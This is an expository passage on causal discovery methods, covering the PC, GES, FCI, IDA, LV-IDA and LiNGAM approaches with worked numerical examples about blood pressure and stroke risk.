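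The premises rule out most patterns of independence in advance. Four variables can show 18,300 different patterns of conditional independence, but causal graphs over them can faithfully produce fewer than 1,000. Robins and colleagues defend this restriction partly because graphs clearly explain how a distribution could have arisen. They also point out that statisticians already rely on something like faithfulness. A researcher who drops a variable from a study because its regression coefficient is near zero, for example, is treating a missing association as a missing effect. A later section discusses the separate question of whether effects in real systems nearly cancel.

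### The PC algorithm, step by step

The best-known procedure of this school is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, who published it in 1991. It assumes that the measured variables include all common causes. The earlier example of anxiety, weight, blood pressure and stroke, with poor sleep added, is large enough to show how it works. Write S for poor sleep, A for anxiety, B for body weight, X for blood pressure and Y for stroke risk, and suppose that the true equations are

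S = noise
A = 0.6S + noise
B = noise
X = 0.5A + 0.5B + noise
Y = 0.4X + noise

with noise variances that give every variable a variance of 1. The graph is S → A → X ← B with X → Y. The algorithm receives only the data.

It first links every pair of variables, which makes ten links. It then removes links by testing for independence, with conditioning sets that grow by one variable at a time.

| Variables held fixed | Links removed |
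|---|---|
| None | S – B, A – B |
| One | S – X and S – Y (given A); A – Y and B – Y (given X) |
| Two | None |

Four links remain: S – A, A – X, B – X and X – Y. The algorithm also records which variables it was holding fixed when it removed each link.

The algorithm uses that record to find colliders. It checks each triple in which the outer two variables are not linked to each other, such as A – X – B. A and B were independent with nothing held fixed, which is possible only if X is a collider, so the algorithm directs the links as A → X ← B. In the triple A – X – Y, A and Y became independent only when X was held fixed, so X is not a collider there.

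In the last stage the algorithm works out which other arrows follow. As before, X – Y must be X → Y to avoid a new collider at X. Guo and Perković (2021), in *Minimal Enumeration of All Possible Total Effects in a Markov Equivalence Class*, list four rules of this kind, which Christopher Meek published in 1995. All four follow from the requirement that no arrow may create a cycle or a new collider between unlinked variables. None of them applies to S – A. The output is the CPDAG

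S — A → X ← B, with X → Y,

which stands for two graphs, one in which poor sleep causes anxiety and one in which anxiety causes poor sleep.

In the running example with X, M and Y, the algorithm removes the link X — Y but finds no collider, so it has no arrows to propagate. It returns the CPDAG X — M — Y, which does not determine the effect of X on Y.

PC's main advantage over its predecessors is that it needs fewer tests. A naive search would test every pair given every subset of the other variables, which for 20 variables is about 50 million tests. But two unlinked variables always become independent given the direct causes of one of them. Those causes are among that variable's neighbours in the current graph, so PC only has to hold neighbours fixed. Maathuis and Nandy report that this makes PC feasible for thousands of variables if the graph has few links, and that in such graphs, with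 Gaussian data, its output converges to the correct CPDAG as the sample grows.

With small samples, some tests give wrong results, and a wrongly removed link changes which tests come next. The output can then depend on the order of the variables in the data file. Maathuis and Nandy describe an analysis of 5,361 genes in 63 yeast cultures, where researchers ran PC on 25 random orderings of the same data. Each run found roughly 5,000 links, but only about 2,000 links appeared in almost all runs. The variant PC-stable finds the same links whatever the order, because it keeps each variable's list of neighbours fixed until all tests that condition on a given number of variables are done.

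### Scoring graphs instead of testing links

Mani, Spirtes and Cooper (2012), in *A theoretical study of Y structures for causal discovery*, point out that in any search based on tests, one test can force the removal of a link even if that makes the rest of the graph fit badly. Score-based methods give each graph a single number that rewards fit and penalises complexity. The best known is greedy equivalence search (GES), which usually starts with no links. It adds the link that improves the score most, repeats this until no addition helps, and then deletes links in the same way. It moves between equivalence classes rather than between single graphs.

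GES needs a score that is the same for all graphs in an equivalence class, so it returns a CPDAG, as PC does. Both methods use the same information in the data. Ni mentions a related approach, justifiable under assumptions weaker than faithfulness, that picks the graph with the fewest edges among those compatible with the data.

### Reading effects off a whole class

A CPDAG with some plain lines can still determine an effect. *Identifying causal effects in maximally oriented partially directed acyclic graphs* (Perković, 2019) gives the condition. A path from X to Y is *possibly causal* if no arrow between any two variables on it points back towards X. For a single X and Y, the total effect is identified exactly when no possibly causal path from X to Y starts with a plain line. If the effect is identified and Y is not a direct cause of X, one can compute it by adjusting for the variables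 that have arrows into X in the CPDAG.

In the five-variable example this gives:

| Effect on stroke risk of | Path in the CPDAG | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | X → Y | 0.4 |
| Anxiety | A → X → Y | 0.2 |
| Weight | B → X → Y | 0.2 |
| Poor sleep | S — A → X → Y | 0.12 or 0 |

Preventing poor sleep lowers stroke risk if poor sleep causes anxiety, but not if anxiety causes poor sleep. The data fit both cases, but an analyst can know the effects of blood pressure and anxiety without knowing which is true. When the condition fails, as it does for poor sleep, an analyst can still list the possible effects, here 0.12 and 0, as the next section does.

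Perković's result also covers interventions on several variables at once, where adjustment can fail even though the effect is identified. Suppose a first dose X₁ changes a symptom V, the symptom influences the second dose X₂, and all three influence the outcome Y. No adjustment set works, because holding V fixed removes part of the effect of the first dose, while leaving it out biases the estimated effect of the second. Her formula instead splits the problem into pieces. In a linear model, regressing Y on X₁, X₂ and V gives coefficients α, β and γ, and regressing V on X₁ gives δ. The joint effects are α + γδ for the first dose and β for the second.

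The condition is demanding because arrows can be inferred only from colliders, and colliders only from independences. If every pair of p variables stays associated whatever other variables are held fixed, no line has an arrow and, as Guo and Perković note, the class contains p! graphs. For ten variables that is 3,628,800. The 25 causal graphs on three labelled variables contain 54 cases in which one variable influences another. The CPDAG identifies the effect in six of these, all of them effects on a collider. This count weights every graph equally, though some may be more common in real systems, and it assumes that there are no hidden common causes.

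### Two independent causes

If hidden common causes are possible, even those six effects are no longer identified. Anxiety and blood pressure might be associated only because social class influences both, as in Papineau's example, and the same could be true of weight and blood pressure. Yet the pattern of independence among A, B, X and Y still identifies one effect, that of blood pressure on stroke risk. This is probably the independence approach's strongest result.

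In the data, weight and anxiety are independent, each is associated with blood pressure, and they become dependent given blood pressure. If blood pressure influenced anxiety, then whatever connects weight to blood pressure would also connect weight to anxiety, and the two would be associated. So blood pressure doesn't influence anxiety, and by the same reasoning it doesn't influence weight. Whatever links each of them to blood pressure, whether a direct effect or a hidden cause, has an arrow pointing into blood pressure.

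X and Y are also associated in the data, and A and B are each independent of Y given X. If Y influenced X, or a hidden cause H influenced both, there would be another arrow into X, which would make X a collider between A and Y. Anxiety and stroke risk would then be associated among people with the same blood pressure. They are not, so X must influence Y, and no hidden cause can influence both. The slope in a regression of Y on X is therefore the total effect of X on Y.

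Models that have the same association between X and Y for other reasons are a useful comparison. In all four models below, A and B each have a correlation of 0.5 with X.

| What connects X and Y | Slope of Y on X | Correlation of A and Y | Same, given X | True effect of X on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| X → Y and a hidden common cause | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.13 | 0.2 |
| A hidden common cause only | 0.4 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
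| Y → X | 0.4 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

Data on X and Y alone could not separate these models. The extra variable A separates the first row from the others, because its correlation with Y vanishes given X only in that row. The method can still go wrong in practice. In the second row, a standard test at the 5 percent level with 200 people would miss the correlation of −0.13 more than half the time, and an analyst who missed it would report an effect twice as large as the true one.

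Researchers call this pattern a Y structure. Mani and colleagues proved that if it scores best among the 543 causal graphs on four variables, in a large enough sample, then X influences Y and no unmeasured common cause affects both. The method therefore doesn't require scoring models with hidden variables, of which there are infinitely many. They proposed it for data sets such as gene measurements, where there are thousands of variables and therefore many sets of four to try.

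Earlier proofs assumed that a case's chance of getting into the data did not depend on the variables, which is doubtful for hospital records. *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2022) proves that the conclusion still holds when selection does depend on them, and also when there are feedback loops. The proof relies largely on the independence of A and B, because if blood pressure influenced who got into the data, this selection would create an association between anxiety and weight, much as holding blood pressure fixed does.

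A known time order can replace one of the two independent causes. Robins and colleagues consider three variables measured in a known order. Each pair is associated, but the first and last are independent given the middle one. Under faithfulness, the middle variable must influence the last, even if there may be hidden causes. If X, M and Y in the running example were measured in that order, the effect of M on Y would be 0.8. The effect of X on M would remain undetermined, because a hidden cause could explain their association.

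Data that fit the pattern are hard to find. Economists usually have trouble finding even one variable that influences a treatment and has no other connection to the outcome. *A conditional independence test for causality in econometrics* (2021) calls finding two that are conditionally independent "practically impossible". That may be too pessimistic for genetics, where there are far more candidates, but searching through many sets of four variables also makes a false match by chance more likely.

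### The FCI algorithm

The Y structure is a special case. The general procedure for data with possible hidden causes is the Fast Causal Inference algorithm (FCI), also from Spirtes and his colleagues. Like PC, FCI removes links by testing for independence. But because some direct causes may be unmeasured, holding a variable's neighbours fixed may not be enough to separate it from a variable it has no link to, so FCI also tries holding more distant variables fixed.

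The output is a *partial ancestral graph*, or PAG, which stands for all graphs, with any number of hidden variables, that imply the same independences among the measured ones. Each end of a link carries one of three marks:

- An arrowhead at B on a link between A and B means that B does not influence A in any of these graphs.
- A plain end at A means that A influences B in all of them.
- A small circle at A means that A influences B in some of them but not in others.

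FCI starts with circles everywhere and replaces one only when the independences require it. For the five-variable example, the result is

S o—o A o→ X ←o B, with X → Y.

Only the effect of blood pressure on stroke risk comes out as certain. The running example gives X o—o M o—o Y. The drug records contain no independences, so every link has a circle at both ends, and running FCI on them supports no causal conclusion.

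FCI can also show that a hidden common cause exists. Suppose A influences only X, B influences only Y, and something unmeasured influences both X and Y. In the data, A is independent of Y and B is independent of X, but X and Y are associated. X cannot influence Y, because A would then be associated with Y, and Y cannot influence X, because B would then be associated with X. FCI therefore puts an arrowhead at both ends of the edge, X ↔ Y, and the effect of X on Y is identified as zero.

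### Effects from a class with hidden causes

When the graph is known, Pearl's *do-calculus* can turn an expression containing do(x) into one that uses only the observational distribution. One of its three rules lets an analyst replace setting a variable with observing it, and another lets the analyst drop an intervention altogether. Each rule applies only if a certain independence holds in a graph with some of the arrows removed. Algorithms based on these rules find a formula whenever one exists.

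Several groups have extended this to cases where the graph is known only up to its equivalence class. Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Järvisalo, in *Do-calculus when the True Graph Is Unknown*, run FCI on the data and pass the independences it finds to a logic solver. The solver produces one graph that fits them, and an algorithm searches for a formula for the effect in that graph. The program then finds which independences the formula depends on and removes every graph in which they hold from the search, since the same formula is valid there. It repeats this until no graphs are left. The effect is identified if every round gives the same formula. In their tests, this was much faster than listing every graph in the class.

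One example has three variables, ordered Z, X, Y, with no independences among them and possible hidden causes. The program finds three candidate formulas for P(y | do(x)): P(y | x), which treats the raw association as the effect; P(y), which means X has no effect on Y; and the average of P(y | x, z) over the population distribution of Z, which adjusts for Z. It also finds graphs in which no formula works. A researcher who knows only the order of the variables can't tell which of these cases applies.

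*Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence* (2018), by Jaber, Zhang and Bareinboim, gives an algorithm that works directly on the PAG and identifies every effect that adjustment can identify. A 2019 version by the same group is complete, meaning that if it finds no formula, the PAG does not identify the effect. *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to data affected by selection.

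These algorithms settle what independences can show about effects, but informative answers are still uncommon. Hyttinen and colleagues generated random graphs with five variables and hidden common causes, and checked whether the effect of one variable, X, on another, Y, was identified. When the graph was known, the effect was often identified, including in many cases where X influenced Y. When only the equivalence class was known, in almost every case either X did not influence Y in any graph of the class, so the effect was zero, or the effect was not identified. Among graphs in which X did influence Y, almost no effects were identified. The rare exceptions seemed to occur in graphs with four to seven links, since additional links often left too few independences to orient the arrows.

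Giving the algorithm the true causal order helped only a little, because knowing that X came before Y does not exclude a hidden cause of both. The simulations used small random graphs and assumed perfect knowledge of the independences, so the rate could be higher in a field where Y structures are common, or lower with real samples. The results match Glymour's remark that his group's programs could infer nothing from many social data sets. Hyttinen and colleagues concluded that only reporting whether an effect is identified would be quite uninformative, so their program returns the list of candidate estimates.

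## The view that one should report every effect the data allow

In 2009 Maathuis and colleagues published a method, now called IDA ("intervention calculus when the DAG is absent"), that returns a list of candidate effects as its final result. If the data are consistent with several graphs, any single estimate depends on an arbitrary choice among them. An equivalence class contains finitely many graphs, and each implies one value for the effect, so an analyst can report every value. If the class is right, one of its graphs is the true one, and the reported values include the true effect.

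### Two ways to compute the list

Both versions of IDA start by estimating the CPDAG, usually with the PC algorithm. The *global* version then lists every graph in the class. For each graph, it regresses Y on X and the direct causes that X has in that graph, and records the coefficient of X. If Y is a direct cause of X, it records 0. For the CPDAG X — M — Y of the running example, this gives:

| Graph | Direct causes of X | Regression | Effect of X on Y |
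|---|---|---|---|
| X → M → Y | none | Y on X | 0.6 |
| X ← M → Y | M | Y on X and M | 0 |
| X ← M ← Y | M | Y on X and M | 0 |

The output is {0.6, 0, 0}.

The *local* version doesn't list graphs, because the regression needs only the direct causes of X. In the CPDAG, any variable with an arrow into X is a direct cause, and any variable joined to X by a plain line might be one. IDA tries every way of choosing causes from the variables joined by plain lines. It rejects any choice that would create a new collider at X, and for each remaining choice it regresses Y on X and the direct causes under that choice. In the example, M is the only variable joined to X, so the choices are "no causes" and "M", and the output is {0.6, 0}.

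The effect of M on Y shows the rejection step. M has plain lines to both X and Y. The effect is 0.8 if neither is a cause of M, 0.8 if only X is, and 0 if only Y is. IDA skips the case where both are causes, because it would make M a collider (X → M ← Y), which the data rule out.

The two versions find the same distinct values. The local version can't miss a value, because it tries every set of direct causes that X has in any graph of the class. It also can't add a false one. Maathuis and colleagues proved that if a choice creates no new collider at X, the remaining plain lines can be directed to produce a graph in the class. The versions differ only in how often each value appears. Two of the three graphs above have the same direct cause of X but differ in the direction of the line between M and Y, so the global version runs the same regression twice.

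The local version is much faster. With nine candidate causes, the global version took about 18 seconds on average and the local version less than a tenth of a second. With 14, at least one of ten global runs had not finished after 48 hours. With 99, the local version took about three seconds. It also handles errors by PC better. In small samples, PC sometimes returns a diagram that matches no equivalence class, and the global version has to repair such a diagram before it can list any graphs.

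### What the list tells an analyst

The list {0.6, 0} says only that raising X by one unit raises the mean of Y by 0.6 or not at all. Other lists are more informative. Take the blood pressure example, and suppose that poor sleep also raises blood pressure directly:

A = 0.6S + noise
X = 0.3S + 0.4A + 0.5B + noise

As before, S is poor sleep, A anxiety, B body weight and X blood pressure, and every variable has variance 1. The CPDAG has arrows from S, A and B into X, because weight is unrelated to the other two and forms colliders with them. The line between sleep and anxiety stays plain. The class therefore contains two graphs:

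| | If poor sleep causes anxiety | If anxiety causes poor sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of poor sleep on blood pressure | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Effect of anxiety on blood pressure | 0.40 | 0.58 |

Neither row contains 0, so both variables influence blood pressure whichever graph is true. All the values are positive, so both effects are positive. The smallest absolute value in each row is a lower bound on the size of the effect, 0.30 for sleep and 0.40 for anxiety. A list such as {−0.5, 0.2} would imply an effect of size at least 0.2 but would not determine its sign.

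Maathuis and colleagues suggest ranking variables by the lower bound on their effects. Here that puts anxiety first, but if poor sleep causes anxiety, sleep is the better target, with an effect of 0.54 against 0.40 for anxiety. This shows only when one compares effects within the same graph, down a column of the table, and the local version of the method doesn't record which values belong to the same graph.

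Outside knowledge can shorten the list. *Interpreting and using CPDAGs with background knowledge* (2017) adapts IDA for analysts who already know some of the edge directions. In the running example, knowing that X causes M also implies M → Y, so the list shrinks to {0.6}.

### When the assumptions fail

Maathuis and colleagues assume that the data are jointly Gaussian, that faithfulness holds and that there are no hidden common causes.

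The Gaussian assumption makes all relationships linear, so one number describes each effect, and it lets PC test for independence by checking whether a correlation is zero. Suppose M is Gaussian with mean 0 and Y = M² + noise. The correlation between M and Y is zero, so PC removes the link and IDA reports no effect, but setting M to 2 instead of 0 raises the mean of Y by 4. If the equations are linear and only the noise is non-Gaussian, IDA's regressions still give the right effects, because they depend only on variances and covariances, as Nandy, Maathuis and Richardson (2017) show in *Estimating the Effect of Joint Interventions from Observational Data*. IDA's list of possible effects may be longer than necessary, though, since non-Gaussian noise can reveal causal directions.

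Without faithfulness, the true value can be missing from the list. The earlier graph with X → Y, X → M and Y → M reproduces the six numbers of the running example through an exact cancellation, and its effect of Y on M is 0.49. PC would still return X — M — Y, and IDA would list 0.625 and 0 as the possible effects of Y on M.

The most serious problem is hidden common causes. For the earlier pair of variables with a correlation of 0.5, IDA returns {0.5, 0}, but if the two share a hidden cause, the effect could be any number. Maathuis and colleagues give a worse case, in which one hidden variable influences X₁ and Y and another influences X₂ and Y. Neither X₁ nor X₂ affects Y. But the variables have the same independences as in the graph X₁ → Y ← X₂, so IDA returns a single nonzero effect for each, and its output gives no sign of the error.

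### A version that allows hidden causes

Malinsky and Spirtes (2016), in *Estimating Causal Effects with Ancestral Graph Markov Models*, replaced PC with FCI, a search procedure that allows for hidden variables. Their method, LV-IDA, lists the graphs that fit FCI's output and looks in each for a set of measured variables that would remove any bias from hidden causes. If it finds one, it estimates the effect by regression, adjusting for that set. If not, it adds "NA" to its list of estimates, which means that a hidden cause could account for any part of the association.

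They simulated a system with eight measured and four hidden variables and gave both methods the exact covariances. The true effect of one variable on another was 0.894. LV-IDA returned {NA, 0.894, 1.345, 1.707}, and IDA returned {1.345, 1.481}. IDA's list is shorter, but it omits the true value, and its lower bound of 1.345 is wrong. LV-IDA's list includes the true value but gives no bound because of the NA. For X and Y in the running example, LV-IDA would return only NA and 0.

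Malinsky and Spirtes also generated 100 random systems of 15 variables, four or five of them hidden, with 1,000 cases each. LV-IDA had a mean squared error of 0.022, compared with 0.056 for IDA. This comparison favours LV-IDA somewhat, because it leaves out the roughly 13 percent of effects for which LV-IDA returned NA and scores each method on the best value in its list. The effects LV-IDA reported as large were more often truly large than those IDA reported as large, but LV-IDA found fewer of the large effects.

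A longer search through the graphs would not replace the NAs with numbers. Guo and Perković cite a proof that if an effect is not identified from FCI's output, it is also not identified in at least one individual graph in the class. In such cases, Malinsky and Spirtes advise measuring more variables or finding another way to identify the effect.

### Changing several variables at once

Geneticists often want to know what happens if they disable two or three genes together, and the number of possible combinations is far too large to test. Nandy and colleagues extended IDA to this problem. Regression alone is not enough. In their example with six variables, X₁ affects X₆ by four routes, three of which pass through X₂. The total effect of X₁ is 1.49, but if someone also holds X₂ at a set value, only the direct route around X₂ remains, and the effect is 0.99. None of the 16 possible regressions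 of X₆ on X₁ and other variables has a coefficient of 0.99 for X₁. They get it by subtraction instead:

effect of X₁ when X₂ is also set = (effect of X₁) − (effect of X₁ on X₂) × (effect of X₂)
= 1.49 − 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.99

Each term on the right is a single-variable effect that one regression can estimate, and the formula holds for any causal order of the variables.

The local shortcut must also be changed when an intervention sets more than one variable. Suppose it sets both X and Y in the running example. Taken separately, X may have no causes or have M as its cause, and the same is true of Y. But X and Y cannot both have no causes, because that would make M a collider. The joint method therefore works out the possible graphs for each group of variables that is connected by plain lines and contains a variable the intervention sets. This becomes too slow for groups of more than about 12 variables,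 which made up about 0.1 percent of the cases in the simulations.

*Identifying Conditional Causal Effects in MPDAGs* (2025) extends the idea to effects within a subgroup, such as patients of a certain age. Its method returns a list of possible formulas instead of numbers.

### Sampling error

One objection to IDA is that its list has no margin of error. The examples so far used exact variances and covariances. With 100 cases from the running example, the estimate of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.13. The coefficient that should be 0 has about the same standard error, so its estimate will typically be around 0.1 above or below zero. Regression coefficients estimated from real data are almost never exactly 0, so the rule that an effect exists if no value is 0 is hard to apply.

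Sampling error also creates duplicates. Guo and Perković simulated 100 cases from a system in which the possible effects of one variable were 3, 2, 1.8 and 0. Local IDA returned {2.9, 2.1, 2.2, 1.9, 0}. The values 2.1 and 2.2 are estimates of the same effect, adjusted for different variables, but a reader would take them for two possible effects. Guo and Perković's procedure finds the shortest possibly causal path from X to Y that begins with an undirected edge, and tries both directions for that edge. It repeats this step only while the effect remains unidentified. They prove that this produces each possible effect once, and in the example it returned {2.9, 2.1, 1.9, 0}. For a joint intervention on two variables with four possible pairs of effects, the earlier joint method returned seven distinct pairs. *Estimate Collapsibility of Causal Effects in Completed Partial DAGs* (2026) reduces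 the work by first removing variables that do not matter for the effect, which in one example cuts the number of graphs from eight to three.

Removing duplicates doesn't help if PC has found the wrong class. In one of Maathuis and colleagues' simulations, the effect was identified and equal to about 0.63. With 1,000 cases, IDA found this value but sometimes also listed 0, because PC made a mistake on some of the 50 data sets. Leaving the true value off the list would be more harmful. Edgar and Battey (2026), in *On inferential equivalence classes of causal models*, argue that modest samples can be compatible with several equivalence classes, and that researchers should report a confidence set of models. Intervals for the effect itself need more work, because researchers use the same data to choose the graph and estimate the effect.

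### Adjusting in a way that suits several graphs

If the graph is uncertain, an analyst can also look for an adjustment set that works in as many of the plausible graphs as possible. *Towards Robust Causal Effect Identification Beyond Markov Equivalence* (Teh, Sadeghi and Soo, 2025) gives conditions under which one formula is correct for every graph in several classes. The effect must be identified in each class, and for a single treatment X it is then enough that X has the same direct causes in all of them. For example, a small sample may leave it unclear whether sleep and anxiety are linked. If blood pressure has the same direct causes either way, the same regression gives its effect on stroke risk.

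Sometimes a larger adjustment set is safer. *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) gives an example in which adjusting for either of two variables, or for both, would be correct if the assumed graph were right. If the graph omits some arrows or hidden common causes, adjusting for both is still valid whenever adjusting for just one is. Adding controls is not always safe, however, as the earlier example with the intermediate variable M showed.

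Hu and van der Pas (2025), in *Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs*, estimate the probability that each adjustment set is valid. They assume that the analyst knows which variables are linked but not the directions, and that X comes before Y. Their program generates many graphs by changing the causal order of the variables, favours those that fit the data well, and counts how often each adjustment set is valid. They tested it on simulated systems of 6 to 20 variables with 100 cases. When the program had to estimate the links too, 60 to 72 percent of its top choices were valid in the true graph, compared with 47 to 55 percent when relying on the single graph found by the GES algorithm. Given the true links, the program reached 66 to 81 percent, so roughly a fifth to a third of its top choices were still invalid.

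### Why the counts are not probabilities

Hu and van der Pas also describe a case where their method fails even with unlimited data. A class contains three graphs in which X comes before Y. Under the true graph the analyst must adjust for a third variable, but under the other two the analyst should adjust for nothing. The method gives the wrong answer a probability of two thirds. The data fit all three graphs equally well, so this probability reflects only the number of graphs that share that answer.

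The same problem affects IDA's global list. If {0.6, 0, 0} is read as a set of equally likely values, the chance that X has an effect is one third. If the researcher also records a variable W that is associated with X and M only through Y, the CPDAG becomes X — M — Y — W, which stands for four graphs, and the list becomes {0.6, 0, 0, 0}. The same reading now gives a chance of one quarter, although W contains no information about whether X causes M or M causes X.

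For this reason, the local version loses less than it seems to by dropping the counts. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting and Sampling Markov Equivalent DAGs with Applications* (2022) describes the counts as useful, with an example in which IDA fails to report that one value occurs in 6 of 10 graphs. Its algorithms make the counting feasible for large classes. But a count becomes a probability only if the analyst believed beforehand that every graph in the class was equally likely. That is a causal assumption, and people who average over graphs have to defend it or replace it with a better one.

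### Ranking candidates for experiments

The main defence of IDA against both objections is that it was built to help decide which experiments to run. The vitamin B2 project had measurements of 4,088 genes from only 71 samples, and no laboratory could alter every gene. Maathuis and colleagues computed each gene's lower bound, repeated this on ten resampled versions of the data, and ranked the genes by the median. The resampling gives some protection against sampling error, and a ranking needs no probabilities for the graphs. About 200 genes stood out, at an estimated false discovery rate below 10 percent. Only one of the top ten was also in the top ten of a standard regression method, so the choice of method matters. The paper had no experimental results to show which method was better, but a later comparison had them from gene deletions in yeast.

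For 78 percent of the genes, the list contained a single value, and no gene had more than five. That share is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on how strict PC's tests are. With looser tests, which let PC keep links on much weaker evidence, the share rose to 98 percent. Weaker evidence can't settle more effects, so the extra links probably created more colliders, and therefore more arrows, in a less reliable graph.

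Malinsky and Spirtes make a similar case for LV-IDA. A laboratory needs only a few strong candidates, so getting the top of the list right matters more than making the list complete. But this approach passes over variables whose effects may be large but whose direction is unclear. X in the running example has a lower bound of 0, so it ranks below a variable whose effect is known to be 0.1, even though the effect of X may be 0.6. Someone who can run experiments might well want to test X first, because a single experiment would settle whether its effect is 0 or 0.6.

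## The view that the shape of the data reveals the direction of cause

Some researchers think that observational data can often settle questions that IDA leaves open, such as whether the effect of X on Y in the running example is 0.6 or 0. IDA uses only the variances and covariances of X, M and Y. If the variables are Gaussian, there is nothing else to use, but the shape of a non-Gaussian distribution can provide more information. For example, IDA treats two scatter plots with the same variances and covariance alike, even if one is an ellipse and the other a parallelogram.

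Inferring the direction of cause from the shape of the data requires assumptions about the noise or the form of the equations. In terms of Ni's definition, the analyst restricts the allowed models until all those that still fit the data share one graph, which gives a single effect.

### Noise that is not Gaussian

*A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery* (Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues, 2006) assumes linear equations, no hidden common causes, and independent noise terms that are all non-Gaussian. This model is usually called LiNGAM.

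Consider the link between X and M. The true equation is M = 0.75X + noise, so regressing M on X leaves M's own noise, which is independent of X. Regressing the wrong way, X on M, gives a slope of 0.75 / 1.5625 = 0.48 and the residual

X − 0.48M = 0.64·(noise of X) − 0.48·(noise of M).

M is itself a mixture of the same two noises, 0.75·(noise of X) + (noise of M). Its covariance with the residual is 0.75 × 0.64 − 0.48 = 0, as in any least-squares regression. But the two need not be independent. LiNGAM assumes continuous noise, but coin flips make the arithmetic easier, so let each noise be 1 or −1 with equal probability:

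| Noise of X | Noise of M | M | Residual of X on M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.16 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.25 | 1.12 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.25 | −1.12 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.75 | −0.16 |

In the wrong direction, the residual is large when M is near 0 and small when M is far from 0, so it depends on M. In the right direction, the residual is 1 or −1 with equal probability whatever the value of X.

Gaussian noises leave no such trace, because jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent. The *Darmois–Skitovich theorem*, which Georges Darmois and V. P. Skitovich proved separately in 1953, shows that this is the only exception. Take independent random variables e₁, …, eₙ and two weighted sums of them:

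L₁ = a₁e₁ + … + aₙeₙ
L₂ = b₁e₁ + … + bₙeₙ

If L₁ and L₂ are independent, then every eⱼ whose weights aⱼ and bⱼ are both nonzero is Gaussian.

Here L₁ is M, L₂ is the residual, and both noises have nonzero weights in both sums, so the residual can be independent of M only if both noises are Gaussian. One non-Gaussian noise is enough to rule out the wrong direction, which is why *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) can relax the original assumption and allow one Gaussian noise in the whole system. With two or more Gaussian noises, some directions may remain undetermined. If only Y's noise were non-Gaussian in the running example, we could tell from the data that M causes Y but not whether X causes M, and the effect of X on Y could still be either 0.6 or 0.

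To handle many variables at once, Shimizu and colleagues use *independent component analysis*, a technique for unmixing signals that come from independent sources. If the noises in the running example are non-Gaussian, it finds three combinations of the variables that are independent of one another:

X,  M − 0.75X,  Y − 0.8M

The technique returns the combinations in no particular order and with arbitrary scales, but because the graph has no cycles, each can be matched to its variable. Y appears in only one combination, so that one must be Y's noise. Of the other two, only M − 0.75X contains M, so it is M's noise. The last is X alone, which is X's noise. Rearranging the combinations gives back the original equations, and therefore the single effect of 0.6. A later version, DirectLiNGAM, skips the unmixing. It looks for a variable that is independent of the residuals when the others are regressed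 on it, places that variable first, subtracts its contribution from the rest and repeats.

LiNGAM does not assume faithfulness, so effects may cancel exactly, but it needs a lot of data. In 1,000 simulated systems of ten variables that satisfied every assumption, Shimizu and colleagues recovered 81 percent of the true links from 1,000 cases and correctly left out 78 percent of the absent ones. With 10,000 cases, the figures were 94 and 90 percent.

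### Curved relationships

Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues (2008), in *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models*, showed that curved relationships, like non-Gaussian noise, can reveal the direction of cause. They assume that each variable is some function of its direct causes plus independent noise. The earlier example Y = M² + noise, where PC misses the link, fits this assumption, and the spread of Y around M² is the same at every value of M. In the reverse direction, M is close to 2 or −2 when Y is about 4, but close to 0 when Y is about 0. No function of Y plus noise of one fixed shape can reproduce that pattern.

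The analyst first checks that the two variables are dependent, then fits a curve in each direction and tests whether the residuals are independent of the supposed cause. If only one direction passes, the analyst takes it as the causal direction. If both pass, the data do not settle the direction, and if neither does, the true process is more complicated than the model allows. Hoyer and colleagues warn that an overfitted curve can let the wrong direction pass, and Ni adds that a poorly fitted one can make the right direction fail.

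Their main theorem shows that a model in the wrong direction rarely fits perfectly. For a given curve and noise distribution, and under mild conditions, the distributions of the cause that also allow a backward model lie in a three-dimensional space, while the space of all distributions is infinite-dimensional. If the cause and the noise are both Gaussian, a model can fit in both directions only if the curve is a straight line.

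In one exception, whether the data reveal a direction depends on which models the analyst considers. Let Y = −X + noise, where X and the noise both have a Gumbel distribution, which is common in the study of extreme events. No linear model fits from Y to X, but a curved one fits exactly. An analyst will therefore find a direction in these data if they assume straight lines, but not if they allow curves.

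Hoyer and colleagues tried the method on three pairs of variables with known directions. A small p-value counts against a direction.

| Data | True direction | p-value, true direction | p-value, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Faithful geyser | Length of eruption → wait until the next | 0.5 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Abalone (a shellfish) | Age → length of shell | 0.19 | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 349 German weather stations | Altitude → temperature | 0.017 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

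The true direction fits far better in all three pairs. In the weather data, though, the method would reject both directions at the 2 percent threshold the same researchers used in their simulations, so it succeeds there only if the two p-values are compared. Three pairs chosen by the method's inventors are also weak evidence about how often it works.

*Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Mooij and colleagues, 2013) extends the idea to any number of variables. The algorithm identifies a variable with no effects by checking that its residual is independent of all the other variables. It then sets that variable aside and repeats the search among the rest.

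### Equal noise variances

Neither method works for linear equations with Gaussian noise. Peters and Bühlmann proved in *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances* (2012) that the data still identify the graph if all the noise terms have the same variance. A variable without causes then has only the noise variance, and every other variable has more because its causes add to it.

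The variances of X, M and Y are 1, 1.5625 and 2. X has the smallest, so it comes first. Once the part that X predicts is subtracted, M has a variance of 1 and Y has 1.64, so M comes second. The graph is X → M → Y and the effect of X on Y is 0.6.

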